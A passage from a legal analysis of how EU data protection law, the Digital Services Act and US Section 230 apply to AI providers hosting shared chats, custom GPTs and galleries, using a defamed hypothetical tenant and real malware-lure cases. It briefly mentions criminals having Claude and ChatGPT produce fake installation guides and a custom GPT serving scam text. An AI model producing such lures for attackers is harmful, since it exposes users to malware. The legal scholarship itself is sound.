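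She sued and won. An appeal court reversed the decision on the ground that Russmedia was merely a host, according to Agence Europe's *CJEU rules that an advertising website can be held responsible*. A higher Romanian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the GDPR required Russmedia to check such advertisements and the identity of the people placing them before publication. It also asked about measures against copying. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, recommended treating Russmedia as a processor with no duty to check the content in advance.

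On 2 December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) disagreed with him and ruled that Russmedia was a controller. According to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, the main reason was that internet users can see a user's advertisement only because of the marketplace. The Court also found that Russmedia published advertisements partly for its own commercial purposes, because its terms let it use, copy, alter and pass them on, and delete them without giving a reason. The user who placed the advertisement was also a controller and shared responsibility with Russmedia.

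The operator's duties begin before publication. The operator must identify advertisements that contain *sensitive data*, a legal category that includes health, sex life, religion and political opinions, and check whether the person placing the advertisement is the person described in it. If not, it must refuse to publish unless the advertiser can show that the person described explicitly consented or that another legal exception applies. The operator must also take security measures to stop other sites from copying such advertisements. No technique stops copying completely, so presumably the operator must make a reasonable effort.

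Russmedia could not rely on the EU's conditional exemption for hosts. The Court treated the publication as Russmedia's own use of personal data, and held that the exemption does not excuse a company from its own duties under the GDPR. The ruling concerned the EU's hosting law of 2000, but the law firm Reed Smith reads it as applying equally to the Digital Services Act. That is probably right, because the Act also leaves the GDPR intact. The Court added that the required checks are not general monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with practice, since an operator can hardly find the sensitive advertisements without looking at the others.

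### From an advertisement to a shared chat

Woods (2025), a law professor, notes that some commentators think the judgment reshapes the duties of online services in the EU, while others doubt that it extends far beyond its facts. The Court wrote about "the operator of an online marketplace", which does not describe an AI company when a user shares a chat.

There is a good case that the reasoning applies anyway. A page on chatgpt.com reaches strangers only because OpenAI stores it, gives it an address and delivers it. OpenAI's reserved rights to remove and promote ChatGPT Sites resemble the terms that counted against Russmedia. An AI provider also has more influence over the content than Russmedia did. Its model wrote half the conversation, and the company decides whether the user's name appears and what crawlers may read.

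The best argument on the other side is that a shared chat has a different purpose from a classified advertisement. An advertisement is meant for everyone, and the site earns money by attracting readers to it. A shared chat usually goes to a few people the user has chosen, and the provider doesn't list it anywhere. In that respect the provider resembles an email service or online storage, which arguably handles the content only on the user's instructions. The Court's checks would also be hard to apply to chats. An operator can ask whether an advertiser is the woman in the photograph, but a chat may mention a dozen people. Political opinions are also sensitive data, so a literal reading could require checks on a conversation about a senator's voting record. There are exceptions, including one for information that people have plainly made public themselves, but a cautious provider might still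 refuse to publish anything that mentions an illness or a political party.

The argument for applying *Russmedia* grows stronger as the audience grows. It is strongest for a public gallery, where the provider chooses what to show everyone for its own commercial benefit. It is nearly as strong for Grok's share links in 2025, because xAI let search engines find them although users had not asked for that. Whether *Russmedia* covers unlisted links is an open question. A court could treat an unlisted link as publication because anyone can open it, or as a private message because few people will.

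Anna Keller's supposed fraud conviction would not trigger the *Russmedia* checks, because the GDPR deals with criminal convictions in a separate article. If the chatbot had invented a psychiatric illness instead, the provider might have had to stop the page from appearing. Keller would still benefit if a court found the provider to be a controller, because a controller must take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, and she could ask it to correct or erase the claim. If the provider and the tenant were both responsible for the harm, she could also seek full compensation from either one, which matters when the person who shared the chat is anonymous or has no money.

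Checking would be less burdensome for an AI provider than for Russmedia in one respect, because the provider already runs a model that can read the conversation. It could have the model look for a named person's medical details when the user presses Share. The model would make mistakes, so warning the user would do less damage than refusing automatically, though it would also protect the patient less. Anthropic says it already prevents users from sharing some artifacts by public link until an uploaded file passes a check, but it does not explain there what it checks for.

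The duty to prevent copying would be harder to meet. A provider can ask archives and scrapers to stay away, but anyone who can open a public page can copy it. Sharing by email invitation avoids much of this difficulty, and perhaps much of the legal dispute, because a chat that only a few named people can open is hard to describe as published.

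## ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act

Data protection law may help a patient or landlord named in a shared chat, but it offers little against a fake download page that names nobody. The Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on hosts, covers both cases. Its notice and action rules would let any of these victims report the page, but it is uncertain how far those rules apply to text that OpenAI's own model wrote.

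### Hosts and platforms

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) defines hosting as "the storage of information provided by, and at the request of, a recipient", meaning a user. An *online platform* is a host that also makes the information available to the public at the user's request, where "the public" means "a potentially unlimited number of third parties". According to Recital 14, one of the explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the Act, other users must be able to reach the information easily, without further action from the person who supplied it. A site that requires an account can still be public if it admits everyone automatically. Email and private messages are not public, because the sender chooses who receives them.

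A host is not a platform if public sharing is only a minor feature that, for technical reasons, cannot work without the main service. The standard example is the comments section of an online newspaper.

The Digital Services Act imposes some duties on all hosts and additional duties on online platforms. Small companies are exempt from the platform duties, but OpenAI and Anthropic are too large to qualify.

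| Rule | What it means for the company | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6 | Not liable for users' illegal content unless it knows of it and fails to act promptly | Every host |
| Article 8 | States may not make it check everything it stores | Every host |
| Article 16 | Must let anyone report illegal content online, decide on the report and tell the sender the result | Every host |
| Article 17 | Must give the user specific reasons for a removal or an account ban | Every host |
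| Article 20 | Must let users and complainants contest a decision free of charge for at least six months, and may not leave the review to software alone | Platforms |
| Article 21 | Must take part in out-of-court dispute settlement, whose outcome does not bind it | Platforms |
| Article 22 | Must give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", expert organizations that a national regulator has approved | Platforms |
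| Article 23 | Must suspend users who often post clearly illegal content, and stop processing reports from people who often send clearly unfounded ones | Platforms |

Under Article 16, a report should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact address. The report gives the host actual knowledge only if a careful host could recognize the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A report of a malware page would pass this test easily. If Anna Keller merely writes that she has no fraud conviction, her report may fail it, because the company can't tell whether she is right. An extract from her criminal record would make her case much stronger. Either way, the company has to decide on her report and tell her the decision. Even if it owes her no damages, a court can order it to remove the page.

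Every host must make it easy to report content, but only platforms must protect the users who shared it against unfounded reports. A host that is not a platform must explain a removal to the user who shared the chat, but it doesn't have to consider an appeal. It also doesn't have to stop processing reports from someone who repeatedly sends false ones.

Trusted flaggers matter for the malware pages, where a delay of hours can mean thousands of visits. A security organization with that status could have its reports handled first, but only at a platform. Article 7 applies to every host and lets a company look for illegal content on its own initiative without losing its exemption for that reason, provided that it works carefully and in good faith. Anthropic could therefore search its shared chats for copies of a reported lure without losing its protection for doing so, unlike Prodigy, which a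 court treated as a publisher in 1995 because it moderated its message boards.

### From a private prompt to a public gallery

The Act treats prompts, answers, links, custom GPTs and gallery pictures differently, even when the same user produces them all.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that OpenAI hosts its users' *prompts*. The user writes the prompt, and OpenAI has to keep it so that the user can continue the conversation or return to it later. They treat this as an implied request for storage. The Act requires a "direct" request only for publication, so an implied one may be enough here, though it stretches the idea of a request. The right to report hardly matters for a prompt that nobody else can see. Article 18 could matter much more, because it requires a host that becomes aware of a suspected crime threatening someone's life to inform the authorities.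 If Lorente and Gardhouse are right, this duty covers what people type into ChatGPT.

A *private answer* is different because the model wrote it. Under Recital 18, the exemption does not cover information that comes from the company. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that answers do not meet the definition of hosted information. So if the tenant shows Keller the false accusation on his screen, she has no right under Article 16 to report it, but OpenAI can't rely on the host's exemption either. Whether she has a claim depends on national law.

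A user who creates a shared link has clearly asked OpenAI to store a copy of the conversation. It is harder to say whether that copy is public. Lorente and Gardhouse think it is not, or not yet, because ChatGPT has no directory or feed where strangers could come across shared conversations. They think OpenAI would have to add something like a public gallery or a search function before these links reached an unlimited audience.

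Recital 14 gives them some support, since a person who creates a link still has to send it to somebody. But the definition itself depends only on whether the number of possible readers is unlimited, and nobody at OpenAI decides who may open a link. Once the tenant has posted it in an open forum, others can read it without any further step. It would be strange to call the fake Homebrew page on claude.ai private after 21,000 visits. A link is probably best treated as public once its user posts it publicly, although the company's duties would then depend on something it may not know about.

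Recital 14 also counts only publication that the user directly requested, which leads to an odd result for the chats that appeared on Google in 2025. ChatGPT users who ticked "Make this chat discoverable" had asked for publication, so OpenAI looked like a platform for those chats. xAI gave Grok users no choice, so it could argue that it was not a platform because they had never asked for publication. A company should not escape duties by publishing more than its users wanted. Data protection law, as the Court of Justice read it in *Russmedia*, may be the better tool against that practice.

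OpenAI's best argument that shared links don't make ChatGPT an online platform may be the Act's exception for minor features. A shared conversation cannot exist without the chatbot that produced it, and ChatGPT would be much the same product without the share button. The argument is weaker for ChatGPT Sites, where publishing is the whole purpose. But Sites resembles ordinary web hosting, which the Act treats as hosting and not necessarily as a platform.

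Custom GPTs are the part of ChatGPT that most clearly qualifies as a platform. Their creators write instructions and upload files, which they expect OpenAI to store until they delete them. Any registered user can search for public custom GPTs inside ChatGPT. Lorente and Gardhouse convincingly conclude that most custom GPTs meet the definition of a platform.

However, a GPT's creator supplies only the instructions, and visitors read the model's answers. In the "Plus 5.6" attack, OpenAI can claim the exemption for storing the criminals' instructions, but it has a much weaker claim for the lie its model wrote from them. This distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants the GPT taken down, because removing it ends both the storage and the lie.

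A *gallery item* is public. On Meta's Vibes feed, users also request publication by posting their videos. Midjourney shows images on its Explore page by default, and could argue that its users never directly requested this. That argument would be risky, because a company that publishes material on its own initiative looks like a publisher rather than a host.

A gallery doesn't lose the exemption merely by ranking its items. Recital 22 treats recommendations the same way the Court of Justice did in the YouTube case. Van de Kerkhof explains in *To Host or Not to Host* that a host must remain neutral towards the content, but that courts treat neutrality as a matter of degree. Hosts may charge money and index users' content, for example. But an image generator is more involved in the content than eBay was when it promoted its sellers' offers, because the generator makes the picture.

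### Whether the user "provides" the model's words

In 2023 the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued that the Act's hosting rules do not cover generative AI. They wrote, as quoted by Lorente and Gardhouse, that users "can hardly be said to provide this information", because the model produces the text. Hacker and colleagues also relied on the eBay judgment, arguing that if a host can lose its neutral position by promoting what users wrote, it should certainly lose it by writing the text itself.

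This is convincing for an answer that stays in the chat, but less so once the user presses Share, because he has then read the text and chosen to publish it. Suppose the tenant pastes the accusation against Keller into a neighbourhood forum. The forum is clearly a host, even though a model wrote the post, just as it would be if he had pasted in a newspaper article. So "provide" cannot simply mean "write". Pressing Share does the same thing in one click, and it would be odd if the tenant provided the text to the forum but not to OpenAI.

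The obvious reply is that, by sharing the accusation, the user gives OpenAI nothing it did not already have. The forum did not help write the accusation, whereas OpenAI's model fabricated it. Recital 18 excludes a company's own information from the exemption, and the user's decision to share the accusation does not change where it came from.

Both arguments have force, but accepting both is awkward under the Act because the same definition of hosting triggers the exemption and the duties. If the tenant provided the text, OpenAI must handle Keller's report but can also claim the exemption. Otherwise, OpenAI loses the exemption, but Keller may also lose her right to a decision on her report. It would be perverse for a company to have fewer duties towards her because its own model wrote the lie.

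Under Recital 18, an active host loses the liability exemptions but is not released from its duties. A court could therefore hold that OpenAI hosts the shared page and must run a reporting system for it, but has no exemption for sentences that its model made up. Van de Kerkhof's account weighs against this reading, since he discusses neutrality as part of what makes a company a hosting provider. In practice the duties probably apply anyway, because a shared conversation normally includes the user's own messages, which the user certainly provided, and no company could sensibly accept reports about only part of a page.

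The answer should also depend on who supplied the harmful claim. The criminals who had Claude repeat a finished installation guide effectively supplied that text, so Anthropic should have the same protection as any other host until somebody reports the page. The tenant asked an honest question and supplied nothing false. In mixed cases, the company usually has a record of who contributed what because it stored the prompts.

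Two German courts have treated a model's output as the company's own. One of them, the Hamburg Regional Court, issued a temporary order against xAI in September 2025 after Grok posted a false claim on X that Campact, a campaign group, received taxpayers' money. The court held that xAI had adopted the claim by publishing it on Grok's account. That reasoning is harder to apply to a shared link, because a user publishes it.

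In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the output they had prompted, but the court held OpenAI responsible because it had chosen the training data and run the models. This reasoning comes closer to Keller's case, since the tenant's question was also simple and the harmful part came from the model. It would help much less against a company whose user had dictated the text.

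Both are first-instance decisions that were open to challenge when issued, and other German courts need not follow them. OpenAI said it disagreed with the Munich ruling and was considering its next steps. Neither case tested whether a user "provides" a model's words by publishing them.

### An exemption in exchange for duties

In *Beyond Intermediaries* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo agree that generative AI fits the Act badly. They suggest applying it anyway, or creating a special regime based on it. AI companies would accept binding duties, such as risk assessments, transparency rules and cooperation with trusted flaggers. In return, they would get the liability exemption that hosts have, and it would cover their models' output. Bassini and Palumbo think imposing strict liability for the output of a "black box" would be wrong, and they expect the exemption to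 help smaller companies in particular.

This would let Keller report the accusation even while it was only an answer in the tenant's private chat, and the company would have to respond. But she would lose any claim for harm done before the company knew about the accusation, which might be most of the harm. The exchange looks better for victims of the malware pages, because criminals wrote or directed those texts and the victims mostly need the host to remove them quickly.

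Bassini and Palumbo also make losing the exemption sound harsher than it is. It does not in itself make a company liable, and the national law that then applies often requires some fault. An AI company would therefore have to defend its conduct in court, but it would not automatically pay for every false sentence. That seems reasonable for a company that trains the model and can reduce its errors.

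Van de Kerkhof instead wants to narrow the exemption, even for ordinary hosts. He argues that many of them run poor reporting systems, earn money from illegal content and have far better tools for finding it than hosts had in 2000. He thinks hosts that neglect their duties should lose their protection. His point about tools is especially strong for companies whose main product is software that can read. If lawmakers offer AI companies an exemption, they should make it conditional in the same way, so that a company that ignores reports loses it.

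### The designation of 31 August 2026

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the Act's strictest tier by designating it a *very large online search engine*, a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that it was the first AI chatbot to receive this designation. The Commission's list gives ChatGPT 159.1 million users, more than Microsoft's Bing but less than half as many as Google Search. OpenAI supplied that figure, up from the 120.4 million it had reported a year earlier.

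The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. A written answer can therefore count as a search result. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and so is "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". A Commission source quoted earlier in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* gave a similar reason, that ChatGPT can direct people to websites. The source added that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT were part of a social network, as Grok is.

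OpenAI now has to assess the serious risks its service creates, including the spread of illegal content, and take measures against them. It must also pay for a yearly independent audit, publish a register of its advertisements and give researchers access to data. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide revenue.

Press accounts differ on when these duties begin. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gave OpenAI until the end of November, and PPC Land (2026) until the end of December. The Commission's press release gives four months, "i.e. by January 2027", which matches the Act's period of four months from the day the Commission notifies the company. MLex's date was therefore a month early, and the other two are practically the same.

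ChatGPT's designation as a search engine gives no new right to a person who reports a malicious shared link. Articles 20 to 23 apply to platforms, so a search engine has no duty under them to hear appeals, give priority to trusted flaggers or act against abusive notices. Articles 16 and 17 apply only to hosts, and the Act does not make clear whether a search engine is one. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that it is, because it stores its users' queries. A person who reports a link therefore still depends on the argument that OpenAI hosts the page.

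The figure of 159.1 million counts only people who use ChatGPT's search function, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Many conversations involve no web search. But they note that OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which could include the chat function.

The same argument could extend to shared pages. The Act requires very large services to consider deliberate manipulation and inauthentic use, and a fake outage notice on chatgpt.com fits that description. Its list of possible remedies includes handling reports faster and changing the interface. The Commission could use that list to press OpenAI to show a clear warning before every user-made page, like the pop-up Tas saw on Gemini. If the Commission reads its decision as covering only search, OpenAI could leave these pages out of its assessment. On 6 November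 2026, the Commission's list still gave the decision as not yet available, so outsiders cannot check whether it covers only search.

Claude and Midjourney are not on the list. The malware pages on claude.ai are as serious as those on chatgpt.com, but Anthropic has only the ordinary duties of a host, or perhaps of a platform.

### Why the platform label was controversial

The Commission could have designated ChatGPT a *very large online platform*, the label it uses for social networks and marketplaces. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* identifies the risk in that choice. Platforms have a liability exemption for other people's content, so the label might have implied that ChatGPT's answers were other people's content. That would have given OpenAI an argument against liability for everything its model writes.

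Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objected that the narrower label leaves the risks of the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency, outside the strongest duties. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor in Amsterdam, sees ChatGPT as a search engine, a platform and something close to a publisher of its own content. The Act has no category for the last of these.

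The worry about the exemption is understandable but probably exaggerated. The exemption applies to hosts of any size and covers only information that users provided. Designation by the Commission cannot make text generated by a model count as user-provided, and the courts would decide that question in any case. The Commission could have designated ChatGPT's public features as a platform without addressing the chat.

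The Commission had done something very similar with WhatsApp in January 2026. The platform rules do not cover private messages, but WhatsApp also has Channels, a feature for broadcasting to the public. According to PPC Land, the Commission designated WhatsApp as a very large platform based on the 51.7 million users of Channels. Snapchat's designation likewise covered the social network and not the messaging service, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. The Act supports this approach, since under Recital 15 its rules apply only to those of a company's services that fall within their scope.

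To treat ChatGPT in the same way, the Commission would have to count the people who use custom GPTs and perhaps those who open shared pages. Lorente and Gardhouse note that the number of custom GPT users is unknown. Even a low number might not prevent ChatGPT from being listed as a very large platform. The Commission still lists Zalando, which sells its own goods alongside those of other traders, although it reports only 26.8 million users for third-party content.

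The 45 million user threshold applies only to the strictest tier of rules. The rules on appeals, trusted flaggers and abusive notices cover any platform not run by a small company. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that supervises OpenAI together with the Commission, could therefore enforce them for public custom GPTs without waiting for another designation.

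## Section 230 and text that a model wrote

A precise report from Anna Keller could make OpenAI lose its exemption under EU law, but it would make no difference in the United States if Section 230 protects the company. Eric Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes a California ruling from July 2025 in favor of a website that had refused to remove a user's accusations, even though the user had agreed to their removal. Keller's position in the United States therefore depends mostly on whether Section 230 also covers text that the host's own model wrote.

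### Who counts as "another" provider

Section 230 bars courts from treating the provider or user of an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". As Ryan (2024) explains in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, a company must meet three conditions to rely on this protection. It must run an "interactive computer service", a term courts read broadly and which probably includes most chatbots. The claim must treat the company as a publisher or speaker, for instance by blaming it for failing to remove a post. And the harmful information must come from someone else.

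AI companies have the most trouble meeting the last condition. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A passage can therefore have two providers, and a company that is one of them can lose its protection even if a user created most of it.

A literal reading of "in part" would remove protection from a forum that corrected a user's spelling. Courts avoid this result with the *material contribution* test, which comes from a 2008 decision about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com. The site made subscribers choose from fixed answers about their sex, sexual orientation and children, and then used the answers to hide listings from people. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 did not protect this, because the site had contributed to the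 alleged housing discrimination. The court held that Section 230 did protect the site's blank box for "additional comments", where subscribers wrote whatever they liked.

A later case about Yelp made the distinction clearer. Section 230 protects a company that does what is necessary to display harmful content, but not one that is responsible for what makes the content illegal. According to Gray and Block's *Beyond the Search Bar*, Google passed this test when a man sued over the short extracts in its search results. Google's software had changed spacing and fonts but had added nothing to the text. The tenant's chatbot, however, invented the fraud conviction.

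### The argument over chatbots

Former Representative Chris Cox and Senator Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, have both suggested that it does not protect generative AI. Cox told The Washington Post in 2023 that the law protects a company only if it did not contribute to creating the content at issue, according to Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. The technology policy scholar Matt Perault reached the same conclusion, arguing that ChatGPT is at least a co-creator of its answers. But he feared that companies would face lawsuits under fifty sets of state laws, restrict their products to avoid them, and leave the market to firms that could afford the lawyers.

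Jess Miers, an internet law specialist, argued for protection in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She compared ChatGPT to the blank comment box on Roommates.com because it writes nothing until a user asks. She also argued that a model's answers derive from other people's text, as do search snippets and autocomplete suggestions, which courts have protected.

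The comparison with the comment box works if the user dictates the accusation, but not for the tenant, who asked an honest question and received a false answer. A blank comment box does not answer questions. The argument about other people's text is weaker still. As Daily Journal's *Defamation by Chatbot* points out, it should fail when the falsehood did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. Miers herself wrote in the comments below her article that "remixing" was not her strongest argument.

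Miers also warned that without immunity companies might stop building safeguards, since safeguards are never perfect. Prodigy did face this problem, because moderating its users' posts increased its legal risk. But a company that is already liable for its model's words gains nothing by letting the model write more false statements. Her worry that people would bait chatbots into defaming them so they could sue is more reasonable, although such a plaintiff would struggle to show that the false statement reached anybody else.

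Gray and Block make the best argument against protection, which is that it could leave a victim with no one to sue. Section 230 normally doesn't do this, because the victim can still sue whoever wrote the text. When an online article by Matt Drudge led to a defamation suit in the 1990s, the court dismissed the claim against AOL, which had carried the article, but the claim against Drudge continued. When a chatbot invents something, there is no human author to sue. Google's AI search summaries once recommended eating a small rock every day, based on a joke article in The Onion that another company had reposted. Neither The Onion nor the other company had done anything wrong, so if Section 230 protected Google, a reader who followed the advice would have no one to sue.

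The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that usually defends Section 230, takes a middle position. According to its 2026 *Generative AI and Section 230*, the law protects a company when the user generated the harmful content or when the AI only gathered existing information, even if that information is defamatory. It does not protect the company when the AI fabricated the harmful part. The law is less clear when the user and the model both contributed, and EFF wants courts to work through those cases individually before Congress writes a rule.

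This is probably the best reading of the current law. Suppose a local blog had falsely reported Keller's conviction and the chatbot repeated the story with a link. EFF's reading would protect the company, and Keller could sue the blogger. But the rock advice shows the difficulty with "gathering", because a summary can be dangerous even when its source is harmless. A Munich court decided a clearer case in 2026. Google's summaries had tied two publishers to scams, though none of the linked pages did, and the court held that the summaries were Google's own content, according to Techdirt's *liability* page.

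### What American courts have decided

No American appeals court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers, partly because the companies have relied on other defenses. After a 14-year-old boy killed himself in 2024, his mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbot he had been talking to. *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company had not invoked Section 230 as of October 2025. The defendants argued instead that the chatbot's words were free speech, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025). In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. The mother's claims concerned the product's design and foreseeable dangers, so they did not depend on treating the company mainly as a publisher.

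Google also left Section 230 out of its motion in the defamation case closest to Keller's. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbots accused him of sexual assault and invented a criminal record for him, and that they continued after he wrote to Google's legal department. Google argued that Starbuck had not shown damage, publication to anyone else, or *actual malice*, the knowing or reckless falsehood that public figures must prove. For that motion only, it accepted that an AI's output can be defamatory. In July 2026, the Delaware judge Meghan Adams (2026) allowed the suit, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, to proceed.

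Starbuck claims that 2,843,917 people received the falsehoods. His source is the chatbot, which is poor evidence because he accuses it of making things up. At this stage, however, a Delaware court generally assumes that a plaintiff's factual claims are true. As a private person, Keller would usually need to show only negligence.

The most relevant ruling on Section 230 itself concerns advertising. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had made the ads with Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that uses AI to write variations of an advertiser's text. In March 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case on Section 230 grounds. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of his opinion, which cites an experiment by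 a Reuters journalist. The journalist asked the tool for an ad about making 10% a week, and it added a line promising "steady weekly income with our proven system". The judge accepted that the tool would not have written such lines without the scammers' prompts, but concluded that "that language is still the creation of Meta".

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar case whose plaintiffs had alleged only that Meta's algorithms spread the scammers' ads. Under the two rulings, Section 230 protected Meta from claims that it distributed fraudulent ads, but not from claims that it helped write them.

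Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who consider *Bouck* unprecedented, argue that a generative tool is as neutral as any other because it works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers. That is true of a ranking system, which adds no statements of its own, but less persuasive for software that writes a new false promise. The lawyers are right that calling Meta the "creator" goes further than the case required. Someone who helps with another person's fraud is usually liable only if they knew about it, whereas a creator can be liable for some kinds of false advertising without proof of knowledge or intent.

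Seeborg's comments on knowledge could also matter for hosts. Meta said it had not known what its ads contained because automated systems reviewed them. He replied that Meta had chosen to use software and could not plead ignorance on that basis. He added that Meta might have learned of the fraud when a scammer typed the prompt. By that reasoning, a shared Claude chat that ends with Claude's own "Scam Warning", like the one Moonlock made, might be evidence that Anthropic knew. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), by law professor Eric Goldman, calls this part of the ruling superficial because the judge never considered when a machine can be said to know something. The criticism is fair, but courts will soon need to answer that question.

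*Bouck* is a weak precedent. The ruling assumed the investors' allegations were true, and no other court has to follow it. In June 2026 Seeborg dismissed the case anyway because federal law bars many state-law suits over false statements that lead people to buy securities. The investors had got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta wrote the statements, but that argument brought their claims under this federal law. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason.

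### Recommendation as the company's own speech

Courts disagree about whether a platform also loses protection by choosing what to show people. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a child who died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that she had seen in other users' videos on her For You page, TikTok's algorithmic feed. The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that selecting and arranging the videos for her was an expressive act and so TikTok's "first-party speech", whereas Section 230 covers only other people's speech.

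Two other appeals courts had ruled the other way in 2019. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes how one protected Facebook's recommendations of Hamas content and the other protected a social network's group recommendations. *Suddeth* follows the second decision.

A company may find it hard to win on both free speech and Section 230. If its ranking is its own expression, the Constitution may protect the ranking, but under *Anderson* Section 230 does not. If the ranking is only a neutral delivery system, Section 230 may protect it, but the Constitution does not. Crowell & Moring's follow-up, *The Pipe, Not the Posts: Part Deux*, draws this inference from a ruling in California against Meta and other platforms, in which a judge found that their feed algorithms were not protected expression. The platforms have appealed.

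### The accusation in four places

Keller's supposed fraud conviction can reach readers in four ways. The table gives the AI company's likely position under Section 230, depending on whether its model invented the conviction or the tenant typed it in.

| Where the passage appears | The model invented the conviction | The tenant supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Private answer | No protection (fairly confident) | Protection (fairly confident) |
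| Share link | No protection (fairly confident) | Protection, even after Keller complains (fairly confident) |
| The company's gallery | No protection (confident) | Protection in most courts, probably none in the Third Circuit (uncertain) |
| Someone else's forum | No protection for the AI company (less confident), but protection for the forum (very confident) | Protection for both (confident) |

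Most of the commentary is about the *private answer*. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), which features the law professor Eugene Volokh, treats the lack of Section 230 protection as settled, which goes somewhat further than the courts have. Even if the provider has no immunity, Keller would have to prove fault and harm, and the harm is small if only her tenant read the answer.

For the share link, the company could argue, as it could under the EU's Digital Services Act, that the tenant provided the text by choosing to publish it. Section 230 leaves less room for that argument because it defines an information content provider as someone responsible for creating or developing the information, and the tenant created nothing by pressing a button. Even if his choice made him partly responsible, the company would remain responsible for its own part. *Bouck* supports the same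 conclusion, since the scammers had also chosen to publish what Meta's tool wrote. Publishing at a user's request therefore probably cannot restore protection for a claim that the model invented.

The tenant may be better protected than OpenAI, because Section 230 covers any "provider or user", and someone who passes on another's words unchanged can often claim immunity. Two cases in Goldman's roundup show the limits of that immunity. In 2025 a federal judge in Missouri refused to protect a state senator for the words he had added when he reposted a false accusation. A Texas appeals court was not convinced that the law protected a man who had republished an inaccurate news article under his own headline after learning of the errors. If the tenant shares the chat without comment, he probably has a defense, which would leave Keller with only OpenAI to sue. In the usual Section 230 case she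 could sue the author but not the host, and here OpenAI is both. If the tenant had published the accusation on a ChatGPT Site, OpenAI's terms might let it recover its costs from him.

In the *gallery*, the company wrote the accusation and chose to show it to strangers, so it can hardly call it somebody else's information. *Anderson* matters only if the user supplied the accusation. In that case, a court in the Third Circuit could hold the company responsible for promoting it, while a court in California would probably follow *Suddeth*. The Third Circuit also suggested that TikTok might have kept its protection if the girl had found the video by searching, so a gallery with a search box may be safer than one with a feed.

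When the passage is posted on *someone else's forum*, the forum's position is about as certain as this area of law gets, because the forum did not write the passage. It does not matter whether a person or a model did. Brown Political Review's *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI* also distinguishes the forum from the model's developer, whose position it treats as an open question. The developer cannot remove the post, and a court might decide that the developer was not responsible for the tenant's decision to copy the passage elsewhere.

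The malware pages divide in the same way. Where criminals had Claude repeat a finished installation guide, Anthropic added nothing to the fraud and could probably claim immunity even if it had ignored AdGuard's or Trend Micro's report. In that sense, its removals were voluntary. OpenAI would have a harder time with the shared conversations in which ChatGPT wrote the fake guide itself, and harder still with the "Plus 5.6" custom GPT, which apparently wrote the false text afresh for each visitor. That is very close to what the investors in *Bouck* alleged. However, in many of these attacks the decisive harm came from a link or command that the criminals supplied, and a court might well decide that this, rather than the model's wording, made the page illegal.

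### What the immunity leaves out

Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law or bar federal sex trafficking and communications privacy claims. Courts have mostly held that the criminal exception does not let victims sue for damages. Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property claims, which is why copyright has a separate safe harbor with its own notice system. The Ninth Circuit still lets hosts claim immunity against intellectual property claims under state law, but many courts elsewhere do not. A celebrity whose face appears in a generated advertisement might therefore have a claim in New York that fails in California, at least if a user supplied the face.

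Section 230 also protects companies that remove material in good faith. Suppose Keller's conviction were real and she got the page removed by calling it a lie. Under EU law the tenant would be entitled to the company's reasons. In the United States he would probably have no right to an explanation and no realistic lawsuit against the company. In October 2025, for example, a California judge rejected a man's complaint that LinkedIn had suspended him because of false reports. An American host that is unsure who is telling the truth can therefore keep a user's page or delete it at little legal risk. If the host's own model wrote the page, only keeping it is risky, so a cautious company will delete it.

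### Congress and the next appeals

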